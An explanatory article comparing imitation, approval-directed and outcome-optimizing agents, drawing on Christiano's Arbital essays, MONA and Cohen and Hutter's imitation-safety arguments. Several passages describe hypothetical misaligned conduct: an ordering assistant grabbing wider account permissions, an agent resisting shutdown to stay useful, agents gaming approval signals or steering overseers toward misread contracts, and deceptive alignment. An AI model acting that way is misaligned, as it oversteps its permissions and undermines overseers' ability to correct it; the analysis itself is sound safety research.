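# Approval-Directed Agents: Between Copying People and Pursuing Outcomes

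## Three ways for a machine to choose an action

An approval-directed agent is a computer system that, at each step, takes the action it predicts a human overseer would rate most highly. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, hosts his essay as *Approval directed agents*. Christiano offered the design as an alternative to goal-directed systems, which choose actions for their results. A less ambitious alternative is to have the machine copy what a person would do in its place.

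Copying looks safe because people know roughly what other people do. A machine that searches for good results may find methods nobody would have tried, and some of them may be ones people would have forbidden. Approval looks like a compromise because a person's judgement still governs every action, but the machine can take actions the person would not have thought of. It is harder to say whether its safety also falls between the other two. The arguments were mostly conceptual until 2025, when a team at Google DeepMind published experiments on MONA, a training method that builds on Christiano's idea.

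Comparing the three designs requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses numerical scores to improve its behaviour.

### An ordering assistant, and the terms for describing it

Suppose a company puts a software assistant in charge of its orders for ten days. Each morning the assistant can either process orders, which yields 1 unit of finished work, or spend the day obtaining wider permissions on the company's accounts, which yields 0. From the day after it obtains them, it can process 3 units a day. A human clerk doing the same job would process 1 unit a day, and a clerk who happened to have the wider permissions would not use them and would still process 1.

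The *state*, s, is whatever about the present situation matters for what comes next. Here it consists of the day and whether the assistant holds the permissions. The *action*, a, is what the assistant does that day, and a *step* is one action and the response to it. A *policy* specifies how to act in every state. The probability that policy π picks action a in state s is written π(a | s), and π(s) gives the probabilities of all the available actions in that state. The clerk's policy, h, puts all its probability on processing orders, with or without permissions.

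The *reward*, r(s, a), is the number that scores a single step, in this case the units of work finished that day. It counts only orders, so it doesn't reflect whether the company would be happy to find its ordering software holding wide permissions over its accounts.

Rewards add up over time into a *return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two reasons to use one: it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. When the length of the task is known, γ can be 1, so the ordering assistant's ten-day return is the total of its daily units. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called *myopic*,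 or short-sighted. The *horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count in a choice, which is one for a myopic agent and ten for an assistant that considers the whole job on its first morning.

The last term matters most for what follows. The *long-run value* of an action, or Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and then following a stated policy:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Vπ(s′)]

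Here s′ is the next state, Vπ(s′) is the expected return from there onward under policy π, and E is an average over chance outcomes. The formula splits an action's value into what it yields now and what it makes possible later. The later value depends on the policy followed after the action. For example, obtaining permissions is useful only if that policy uses them.

### Copying, pursuing outcomes, seeking approval

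Under the copying rule, the agent draws an action from h(s), so it takes each action as often as the person would. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning in nearly these terms. An expert supplies examples, which in the simplest case are pairs of a state and the action taken in it, and the learner uses them to approximate the expert's policy. They stress that the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, and in general not to improve on it.

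Their survey illustrates what the learner sees with a driver who turns right at a crossroads. The record includes the right turn, but not the driver's 80% chance of turning right and 20% chance of turning left. Learning from those probabilities is a different method, called knowledge distillation. With enough recorded turns, though, about four-fifths will be right turns, and a learner that matches the record will go left on about one visit in five. A learner that always made the most common turn would never go left, so it would not be a copy of that driver.

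An ordering assistant that copies the clerk processes orders every day, as the clerk does, and finishes with 10 units.

A machine can learn from a person without copying them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also cover inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers from the same kind of examples what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximize that reward, sometimes outperforming the expert. Although the data comes from a person, the machine chooses its actions by optimizing outcomes.

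That rule is to take the action with the highest Q⋆(s, a), which is the largest expected sum of rewards from here on if the assistant takes that action and then follows the best available policy. For the assistant, this means getting the permissions on day one. It earns nothing that day and 3 units on each of the nine remaining days, for a total of 27. Waiting until day two would lower the total to 25, and each further day of waiting would lower it by another 2. Even on the ninth morning, getting the permissions is better than going without them, since 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1.

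An assistant needs little foresight to seek the permissions. A myopic assistant, which considers only one day's reward, processes orders every day and ends with 10, the same total as the copy, though it has never seen the clerk at work. If it considers two days' reward, it seeks the permissions immediately. With discounting over the full ten days, it starts to seek them when γ reaches roughly one third, which is far more short-sighted than the settings in the survey's example.

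The approval rule is to take the action with the highest E[A(s, a)], where A(s, a) is the rating the overseer would give action a in state s. In Christiano's version on Arbital, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The rule uses an expected rating because Arthur may be unsure what Hugh would say. It does not sum ratings over steps, so Hugh's view of tomorrow's action affects today's choice only to the extent that Hugh considers tomorrow when he rates today's action.

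Chatbot training uses both copying and rating. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own answers, and a second model, fitted to human preferences, scores them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the second procedure is "not just supervised fine-tuning with a different loss". Because the scores go to the model's own answers, training can reinforce a high-scoring answer that no person ever wrote, which pure copying cannot do.

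What an approval-directed assistant does on the first morning depends on how the overseer rates actions, which has not yet been specified. She might rate each action by the work finished that day, by how well she could carry on from there herself, or by the total she predicts for all ten days with the assistant still in charge. These are all sensible ways to judge how good an action is, but they may give different answers.

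### What receives the score, and who looks ahead

The three rules differ in what they compare or score and in where the agent's foresight comes from. Foresight here means whatever causes the agent to act today in a way that brings benefits later.

| Rule | In symbols | What the rule compares or scores | Source of foresight | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | draw a from h(s) | the match with a person's actions | the person copied | 10 |
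| Approval | a with the highest E[A(s, a)] | a single action | the overseer | depends on the ratings |
| Outcome optimization | a with the highest Q⋆(s, a) | the results over many steps | the optimization itself | 27 |

A copy can act with foresight even though nothing in its training looks ahead. *MONA*, a blog post by the DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, compares this to language models, which learn to predict one word-fragment at a time but still write coherent paragraphs because the people whose text they learned from were planning ahead. If a clerk orders packaging a week before the busy season, the clerk's copy will do the same, without anyone having to work out what the packaging is worth.

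The other two rules are called *foresight-via-reward* and *foresight-via-optimization* in the post. In foresight-via-reward, the person who sets the score bases it on where she thinks an action is likely to lead. In foresight-via-optimization, the training process credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whether or not anyone foresaw them. According to the post, foresight-via-reward is much easier to understand and control, because an action gets credit for its consequences only when a human thought them likely and good.

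*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, puts this into a formula. It trains an agent to maximize rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a), where rᴵ is the ordinary immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The formula for long-run value has the same first term, but its second term is the return that will really follow, which *MONA* replaces with the overseer's estimate. In practice, *MONA* allows that one number may cover both terms, and that number is then the rating A(s, a) of the approval rule. *MONA* also says the overseer should not base the rating on what the action turned out to cause.

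Scoring each action separately does not make an agent approval-directed if training still optimizes over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues discuss process supervision, in which evaluators score each step of a task instead of only the end product. If training then adds up those scores over the whole task, the agent learns to choose early steps that raise later scores, which makes it an outcome optimizer whose outcome is the total score. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent preprint that reproduces part of the DeepMind work, notes that an agent that plans over many steps can game its approval signal, and that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on an exploit that is rewarded immediately.

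The distinction between scoring an action and scoring a result is also less sharp than it looks in the table. In a second Arbital article, on what he calls act-based agents (a group that includes both approval-directed agents and agents that copy people), Christiano considers a machine choosing a chess move. A person can have a preference about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keep the bishop), the game (win it), what winning would bring (respect for the research team), and finally living a fulfilling life. Christiano says he does not know exactly where the important differences lie in this range. An overseer who approves of castling because it seems likely to win the game is scoring an action by its expected result.

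### In what sense approval lies in the middle

The claim that approval sits between the other two rules can be made precise. Suppose the overseer rates each action by Qh(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes that action and a person chooses every later one. Farquhar and colleagues describe copying as a "0-step" improvement on the person, approval with these ratings as a 1-step improvement, and ordinary reinforcement learning as optimization over the full horizon. With these ratings, the agent may choose an action the person wouldn't, but it has to judge that action as if the person will take over afterwards.

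The rule is older than MONA. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) lists it among the ways to learn from an expert. An apprentice can mimic the expert's actions, or it can learn to predict the expert's Q-values and take the action with the highest one.

That middle position depends on one particular way of rating. Without it, approval resembles copying in one respect and outcome optimization in another. Like copying, it has limited foresight. Christiano's article on act-based agents lists as a drawback of the whole group that "they only have as much foresight as the user", and he thinks this is partly why they are robust. Like outcome optimization, it always selects the highest-scoring option. If a clerk would take a certain action one day in a thousand, a faithful copy takes it about that often. If the overseer would rate that action highest, the approval-directed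 agent takes it every time the situation comes up. The same is true of an action that no clerk has ever taken.

So whether approval is also a midpoint in safety depends on why copying is safe, which the formulas don't show. If copying is safe because the agent's plans extend no further than a person can foresee, an approval-directed agent plausibly keeps that protection. But if copying is safe because a person would actually have taken each action, the agent loses that protection as soon as it starts picking the action with the highest rating.

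## How an approval-directed agent chooses

Arthur, the agent in Christiano's proposal, uses a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh doesn't have to give the rating himself. Nothing else in the procedure refers to what happens in the world, so any concern for consequences has to come from Hugh's ratings.

If the estimates are sound, no other procedure picks actions that Hugh would rate higher, but those actions aren't necessarily the best available. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and a stronger player than Hugh will exploit some of them.

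### Why Hugh need not rate every action

Christiano argues in his 2014 essay on Arbital that Arthur can save Hugh work even though Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, and hypothetical ratings take none of his time, so he can oversee many agents like Arthur at once and still have the day free.

Unlike the real Hugh, the hypothetical Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur has to make in a second, with the help of powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also judge the smaller choices that go into a decision. A chess program, for example, makes many small choices about which lines of play to explore before it moves. Christiano thinks that if Hugh's careful judgement guided each of those choices, and not just the final move, the program could be much smarter than Hugh.

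In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, estimates that one person going about the day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. IDA is a family of training schemes that Christiano developed later. Byrnes thinks useful AI labour would probably take billions or trillions of evaluations. No company could hire enough people to make them all, so a learned model has to stand in for Hugh. Byrnes lists as an open problem what happens when the model's judgments differ from Hugh's.

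In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on Arbital, Christiano describes a simple way to train the stand-in. He defines an action's rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him about the action instead of taking it. Each time Arthur proposes an action, he asks the real Hugh with some probability, and Hugh's answers train a model of his judgement. Suppose an ordering assistant makes 10,000 small decisions a day and Hugh reviews one in a thousand. He gives about ten ratings a day, and the model supplies the rest.

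When the stakes are high, Christiano wants Hugh to make Arthur consult him occasionally, even when Arthur already predicts Hugh's answer correctly. This is because an agent that asks only when it is unsure won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

### Three definitions of approval

To write the program, a programmer has to define "the rating Hugh would give". Christiano assumes that the intelligent part is already available as a black box, and considers how the programmer could specify Hugh's approval to three different boxes, from the easiest to work with to the hardest.

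**Natural language.** The easiest box to use assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary English. The programmer describes a Hugh who understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and rates action *a* from 0 to 1. The program uses the box to predict his rating. If the box gives 60% to a rating of 0.9 and 40% to a rating of 0.4, the expected rating is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. The program repeats this for every action and chooses the one with the highest expected rating. The programmer can replace Hugh with a wiser overseer by changing the description. In 2014 such a box was hypothetical. A present-day language model can give an answer, although it may not match Hugh's.

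Christiano limits Hugh's reflection to a few hours because very long reflection might change him. Hugh could come to care less about the real world, or convince himself that he is living in a simulation. A few hours at his own desk under normal conditions is close enough to ordinary life that his answer shouldn't be very surprising.

**Mathematics.** At the other extreme, the box handles only exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer then has to write Hugh and his reflection as a computation. Christiano had tried something similar for goals in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out what is good. Christiano believed his was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider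 it an adequate solution.

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano defines reflection as an operation on any function J that answers questions. A person gets a question, two days to think, and permission to consult J as often as she likes. Her answers define a new function, R[J], which should be at least as good as J because she could consult J throughout. If R[J] = J, more reflection changes nothing, and he says that J reflects her considered judgement.

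Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a J always exists if J can answer at random. Without randomness, there may be none. For example, if a person always answers a yes-or-no question with the opposite of J's answer, neither "yes" nor "no" is stable. But if J answers "yes" with probability p, she answers "yes" with probability 1 − p, and the two match when p = 1/2. Stability is a weak test, though, because if the person repeats J's answers, every J passes, even one whose answers are foolish.

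Another candidate, *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes a person who can question a machine that imitates her perfectly. The person it imitates has the same kind of machine, and so on without end. Christiano called this his best precise model of a human's enlightened judgement, but also "pretty problematic".

The remaining box is a function learner. Given example pairs of inputs and outputs, it predicts the output for a new input. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two series, its observations and the approval values of actions at each time. At time T, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval for time T, then records its next observation. Hugh can rate any action at any time, and Arthur updates its model.

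Here nobody states what the ratings mean, so Arthur has to infer their meaning from the numbers Hugh enters. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. But it needs the least philosophy, and in his follow-up on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, he preferred supervised learning (fitting a model to labelled examples). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) later trained agents on approval feedback in simulated 3D environments.

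Learning from examples limits how long Hugh can reflect, because he has to actually do the reflecting before he labels the training data. A hypothetical Hugh can reflect for as long as the definition allows. Christiano had in mind something like a week of work with the help of existing AI systems, and he left open whether a person would then be well enough informed to judge.

### How Hugh should rate: the bridge

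Hugh still has to decide how to use the scale. Christiano starts from the idea that Hugh should rate one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences. In the simplest scheme, Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. This would work if Arthur could predict Hugh's answers exactly, because Arthur would in effect be following Hugh's instructions, but it fails when Arthur is uncertain about those answers.

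In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1% probability to the bridge collapsing, and it also believes that Hugh knows for sure whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a short detour. If the bridge is sound, Hugh rates crossing 1 and the detour 0. If the bridge is about to fail, he rates them the other way round. Arthur's expected ratings are:

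Crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

So Arthur crosses, accepting a 1% risk of disaster to avoid a short detour. It would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%, because crossing would have a 51% chance of being the best action. The ratings record only which action is best, so an agent that maximizes them picks the action most likely to be best, no matter how bad the result is when it isn't.

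One fix is for Hugh's ratings to reflect the stakes. Suppose he gives 1 for crossing safely, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, and 0.999 for the detour. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so Arthur takes it. If Hugh rated the detour 0.98, Arthur would cross. For Arthur to take the detour at a 1% risk of collapse, Hugh must treat the collapse as more than a hundred times as bad as the detour.

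Hugh can also rate each action by whether it was the best choice given what Arthur knew. Hugh may know that the bridge is sound, but Arthur doesn't, so the detour is the right decision for him. Hugh therefore gives the detour 1 and crossing 0 whether or not the bridge is sound, and would rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew it was safe.

| How Hugh rates | If the bridge is sound (cross / detour) | If it will collapse (cross / detour) | Expected rating (cross / detour) | Arthur's choice |
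|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | cross |
| By the stakes | 1 / 0.999 | 0 / 0.999 | 0.99 / 0.999 | detour |
| By what was best given Arthur's knowledge | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | detour |

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably rate by both the stakes and Arthur's knowledge. The first requires him to put sensible numbers on outcomes. The second requires him to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it was considering, which may be difficult if Arthur's reasoning is unlike a person's. Christiano suggests giving Hugh the time and resources to study that reasoning, or having him approve only of internal changes that Arthur can make understandable to him.

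The rating scale also affects whether Arthur asks for help. Suppose it can stop and ask Hugh about the bridge. Under the 1-or-0 scheme, asking always gets a 0, because Hugh already knows the answer and so always sees that either crossing or taking the detour at once would be better. Under ratings by the stakes, if asking is a tenth as bad as taking the detour, the expected rating for asking is about 0.9999, and Arthur asks.

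### The advantages Christiano claims

The follow-up on Arbital compares two designs. One agent picks the action with the highest V(a), which is how good its human operator would consider action *a* on reflection. The other maximizes a utility function U, which scores how good each possible outcome is.

The second agent's builder has to get U right at the start. An agent with the wrong U has no reason to correct it, because any correction makes things worse as judged by U. Christiano calls this "lock-in", and it also applies to less visible design choices: the prior (the probabilities the agent starts with), the decision theory (its rule for turning beliefs and preferences into choices), and its treatment of infinite stakes.

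With V, all of these questions stay open to the operator's judgement whenever they matter. If the agent's decision theory recommends something the operator would find repugnant, V gives that action a low score and the agent doesn't take it. An agent with a fixed prior might try to make future AI systems use the same one, while an approval-directed agent would defer to the operator on which prior they should have. The operator can also approve of changes that stop the agent from being approval-directed.

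This works only for mistakes that the operator would notice. Christiano limits the claim about decision theory to "recognizably repugnant consequences". A slightly bad prior could last for years if the actions it produced were only slightly bad and looked reasonable. But he expects the design to fail gracefully, so that a careless overseer would get a sluggish agent rather than a hostile one.

Another advantage is that the agent accepts correction, a property researchers call *corrigibility*. Suppose the user has firmly told an agent to turn off, but the agent calculates that it could serve her better by staying on. An agent that maximizes how well it serves her has a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent shuts down if she would rate shutting down higher than staying on. Its own estimate of its usefulness matters only to the extent that it would change her rating.

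Christiano borrows a more extreme case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. An agent that is uncertain about human values considers taking the user's brain apart to learn what it contains. The plan may appeal to an agent that wants better information, but an agent that predicts approval would see it as terrible, even with very little understanding of people. The user could in principle approve, but she should do so only if the agent's confidence were justified and the case urgent enough. In that case, Christiano thinks the agent should go ahead.

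He concedes that this does little to explain how a reasoner should allow for flaws in its own reasoning. The agent behaves cautiously because the overseer wants caution, so the overseer is left with the philosophical problem.

Christiano's remaining argument is that an overseer needs to know less to score an action than to score a whole future. A future might span billions of years and include societies very different from ours, so she would have to settle what she values and learn more than humanity yet knows before she could score it. Christiano argues that she can score an action well enough to guide an AI system if she knows everything that system knows, and that she needs to know nothing more.

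He illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which. Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in A. The overseer can guide the agent well without finding the diamond, as long as she considers the same evidence for at least as long, concludes that A is the better bet, and rates choosing A higher. The agent then does as well by predicting her opinion as by predicting where the diamond is.

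It does no harm here if she knows more than the agent. If she knew exactly where the diamond was and rated the right box 1 and the wrong one 0, the agent would expect 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B and would still choose A. The bridge example is different because one mistake there is far worse than the other. It does cause harm if she knows less than the agent. If the agent has seen a clue that she hasn't, and her evidence points to B, the agent will choose B even though its own evidence favours A.

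Christiano thinks this makes a large practical difference. If judging an action requires only the agent's own knowledge, people can judge actions in the real world with help from AI systems, and use their judgments as training data. He wrote that this turns the scheme into "something we could literally build today". But the people then have to understand everything their AI systems understand, and Christiano considers it a key open question whether they can.

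### Approval inside the agent

All of this concerns Arthur's final actions. To choose them, Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might run a particular calculation because the result will make its predictions more accurate. It would then be choosing that calculation to achieve a goal, so an agent that looks approval-directed from outside could be pursuing goals internally.

Christiano would fix this by having Hugh's judgement govern the internal decisions as well. Arthur would use a separate function Vᵢ for each internal decision i, such as what to calculate next or which options to examine, instead of one function V for the final action. Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly.

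This changes what happens when Hugh makes mistakes. Suppose Arthur is choosing among a million possible supply contracts. Hugh would rate the best honest one 0.95, but he would rate another 0.99 because he would misread one of its clauses. An agent that maximizes approval overall searches the whole set and picks the misleading contract because Hugh would rate it highest. If Hugh's judgement also governs the search, Arthur never looks for wording that Hugh would misread, because Hugh would rate that step very low. Arthur could still come across the contract during an honest search. Christiano's test would then be whether the contract wins approval "for approved reasons".

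An approval-directed agent can't decide every low-level step by working out whether Hugh would approve of it. A processor moves data from one register to another because the next instruction requires it. If it first had to work out whether Hugh would approve, it would have to move more data, which would need the same check, and so on for ever. Christiano points out that goal-directed programs have the same limit. At the lowest level, both kinds of agent follow instructions and rules of thumb that someone chose, or that training selected, because they tend to produce the right overall behaviour.

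People may already do something like this. Byrnes describes a man called Alex who admires an honest friend, also called Hugh, and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex could win Hugh's praise by deceiving him. But while planning, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the deception, and that counts against the plan before Alex acts. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can judge its own plans by someone else's approval. He doesn't know whether it points to a safe design for AI, and he notes that other motives can outweigh the friend's imagined disapproval.

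In 2014 Christiano listed three big concerns about approval-directed agents: whether they could be about as useful as goal-directed ones, whether programmers could define them by examples, and whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent one without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two. He called the third "probably the most important follow-up question" and said the answer would depend on how AI developed.

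How an agent is built matters because a programmer can inspect only the parts visible to her. Christiano imagined a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that behave best in tests. This gives the programmer no control over how the winning agent works inside. An agent that earned high approval in every test might have been pursuing something else that coincided with approval in those tests. Christiano compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness without making them reliable maximizers of it. He initially concluded that such a search couldn't produce approval-directed agents, but later dropped that conclusion. He also acknowledged that building a goal-directed agent this way would raise much the same problem, and he thought such a search unlikely.

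Neural networks are somewhere in between. Backpropagation, the standard method for training them, works out how much each internal connection contributed to an error in the output and adjusts the connection accordingly. In the follow-up on Arbital, Christiano describes this as a simple rule of thumb for getting from V to the many Vᵢ. If the rule is too crude, the internal parts end up optimized only for the final score, and an agent built that way would choose the misleading contract.

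By then he was less troubled by that arrangement. He argued that any bad action proposed by a faulty internal notion of goal-seeking would get a low score, so the faulty notion could do harm only by causing irreversible damage while Arthur was choosing a single action. His best counterexample was extortion, in which someone threatens the part of Arthur that manages memory into forgetting a crucial fact, but he didn't take it very seriously. His argument handles confused reasoning better than it handles Hugh's mistakes, because a bad action still gets a high score if Hugh wrongly thinks it is good.

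### Act-based agents

On Arbital, Christiano lists three kinds of *act-based agents*, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. They are approval-directed agents, imitation learners, and narrow value learners. A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take.

Suppose a shop manager needs boxes before a busy week and has an agent order them. An imitation learner places the order she would have placed. An approval-directed agent considers the possible orders and places the one she would rate highest, which may be from a supplier she has never used. A narrow value learner infers that she wants enough boxes by Friday without overspending, and chooses an order that achieves that.

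All three serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what she wants done now as a step towards whatever else she wants. None of them needs a theory of what she would want for the whole future. "Narrow" distinguishes them from a system that tries to learn all her values and then pursues them by itself. If she changes her mind about the busy week, all three should change course, because her wish to be able to change her mind is itself one of her short-term preferences.

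Christiano imagines people and AI systems growing more capable together, with the machines helping people do whatever they want at the time. The machines don't take an action if people can't understand how it serves their goals. He thinks this arrangement has to last, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today and has made all present thinking about AI obsolete.

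## Where copying a person breaks down

The safety case for copying people starts from the fact that nobody has ever gained control over all of humanity. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a machine that gained such control, and then caused or allowed human extinction, would be a very poor imitation of any person, not least because very few people would accept extinction. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so its training pushes it away from such behaviour.

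In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano writes that the main advantage of a copy is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Its user can be confident that it won't plan to take over the world unless she would do so in its place. He imagines her taking its place by operating the machine remotely, so that her outputs have the same format as the machine's.

The historical premise is weaker than it looks, because nobody has ever been able to control everyone, and we are largely guessing what people would do if they could. The premise about extinction doesn't depend on history in this way, but it leaves open whether a copy with enough power would rule over people without killing them.

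### A copy that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give a mathematical version of the guarantee in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner starts with a list of candidate models of the person and gives each a probability, which it updates whenever the person acts. To choose its own action, it takes the few most probable candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If the candidates disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person to act instead.

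Suppose two candidate models of a clerk remain. One assigns a 90% probability to her processing an order and 10% to her delaying it, while the other assigns 60% and 40%. The learner processes the order with 60% probability, delays it with 10%, and hands the decision to the clerk with 30%. If either model assigns zero probability to her deleting the order, the learner never deletes it on its own.

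Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, there is an upper limit on its probability with the learner acting. This holds even though the learner starts out ignorant and the world never resets. The learner also asks for help less often over time. In a simulation, it stood in for a travel agent whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client left. About three-eighths of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

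The proof assumes that the person's real policy is on the list of candidates. In theory the list can include every computable policy, but a practical learner has far fewer to choose from. The proof also assumes that the learner can perform any action it predicts.

### Objections to the argument for copying

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a machine copying a person could still be dangerous. In most of them, part of the machine pursues its own goals while the machine as a whole appears to imitate the person.

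David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a machine trained on human decisions will learn an approximation of human planning, and may get it wrong in a dangerous way. For example, a person might plan only a certain distance ahead, and the machine might learn to plan as she does but without that limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner willing to take over the world to guarantee its result would behave unlike any person in the training data. A machine clever enough to take over the world should be able to learn the difference.

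Another argument, from Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, so a predictor may contain a part whose goal is accuracy, and that part could seek control over people to get more resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. They argue that the simplest model of its situation is therefore one in which its choices can't have outside effects, so it has no reason to try to influence the outside world.

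The deceptive alignment argument adapts work by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this argument, a planner inside the network imitates people during training so that training won't alter it, then pursues its own goal once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must also contain a part that predicts the person. During training, the planner's only useful job is to let that prediction through, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. They therefore expect training to gradually remove the planner. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on how the network is built.

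Their other replies are shorter to state:

- Yudkowsky also argues that a machine able to simulate human planning has the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter say that a simulated plan does nothing until something carries it out, and nothing in the argument explains why the machine would.
- The writer Gwern Branwen imagines a text predictor that comes to believe it is continuing a story about an AI that takes over. The imitated author, they reply, doesn't know how to take over the real world and so can't write a plan that works.
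- Christiano has suggested that a predictor might take seriously the idea that alien intelligences generated its data and will later insert well-timed errors. They answer that a simpler explanation would leave the aliens out.

All of these replies concern a machine that imitates well. Christiano's own objection to copying is about machines that can't.

### The robot and the blocks

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano's main concern is that people and machines have different abilities. A machine can be superhuman in many respects but unable to do something a person does easily, and he expects most realistic systems to be unable to mimic people exactly in any rich domain. He is less worried that the person may not be good at the task, since the machine could imitate a person who has help from another AI system.

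In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

The person never stacks the blocks slowly, but she fails to stack them on 5% of trials. A robot that always stacks them slowly would never match her, while one that always fails would match her on that 5%. A robot that maximizes the chance of doing what the person does will therefore fail every time.

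A standard measure of how far one pattern of behaviour is from another gives the same answer. If R(b) is the probability that the robot shows behaviour b, and H(b) is the probability that the human does, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the robot from the human is

D(R‖H) = Σ R(b) · ln(R(b) / H(b))

where the sum covers everything the robot might do. If the robot always fails, the only term is 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. If it always stacks slowly, the term is 1 × ln(1 / 0), which is infinite.

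| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person on a trial | Divergence from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | ln 20 ≈ 3.0 |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite |

The last robot succeeds exactly as often as the person, yet it scores worse than the one that never succeeds. This would be true even if the divergence were finite. If the person stacked slowly once in a million trials, the robot that always stacks slowly would have a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, which is still much worse than 3.0. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from human to robot, doesn't help either. It is infinite for all three robots, because the person often stacks quickly and they never do.

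With a different measure of closeness, the robot would stack the blocks. Suppose the programmer sets slow success at distance 0.2 from fast success, and failure at distance 1 from both. If we match the robot's trials with the person's as closely as possible, the average distance is 0.95 for the robot that always fails, 0.24 for the one that always stacks slowly, and 0.19 for the one that stacks slowly 95% of the time. But the programmer has then had to decide that speed matters less than whether the pile stands. This is easy to decide for blocks, but the same kind of decision for a legal argument or a piece of software may be about as hard as judging the work itself.

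The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which she never does herself. Christiano concludes that a machine trained to imitate its user isn't guaranteed to do only what the user would do, and that the user wouldn't want that guarantee. What the machine does depends on how it approximates behavior it can't reproduce.

### Meeting halfway

One fix is for the person to slow down. If she takes 10 seconds, the robot can copy her successes, and stacking the blocks becomes a better imitation than dropping them. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a three-player game. Hugh is again the overseer and Arthur the AI system. Eva, a second AI system, looks at what each of them did and guesses who did which.

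Hugh must always perform the task, and within that limit he tries to make Eva think he is Arthur. Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries to pass for Hugh. Eva scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur's score is the negative of hers. If she can do no better than chance, both have an expected score of 0. The design extends generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them, by having the person being imitated help the imitator.

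In the block-stacking example, Eva would first learn that whoever stacks the blocks in 3 seconds is Hugh. Hugh can see this rule and slow down. Arthur can't pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh now never fails and Eva can tell a standing pile from a collapsed one. So Arthur learns to stack the blocks slowly.

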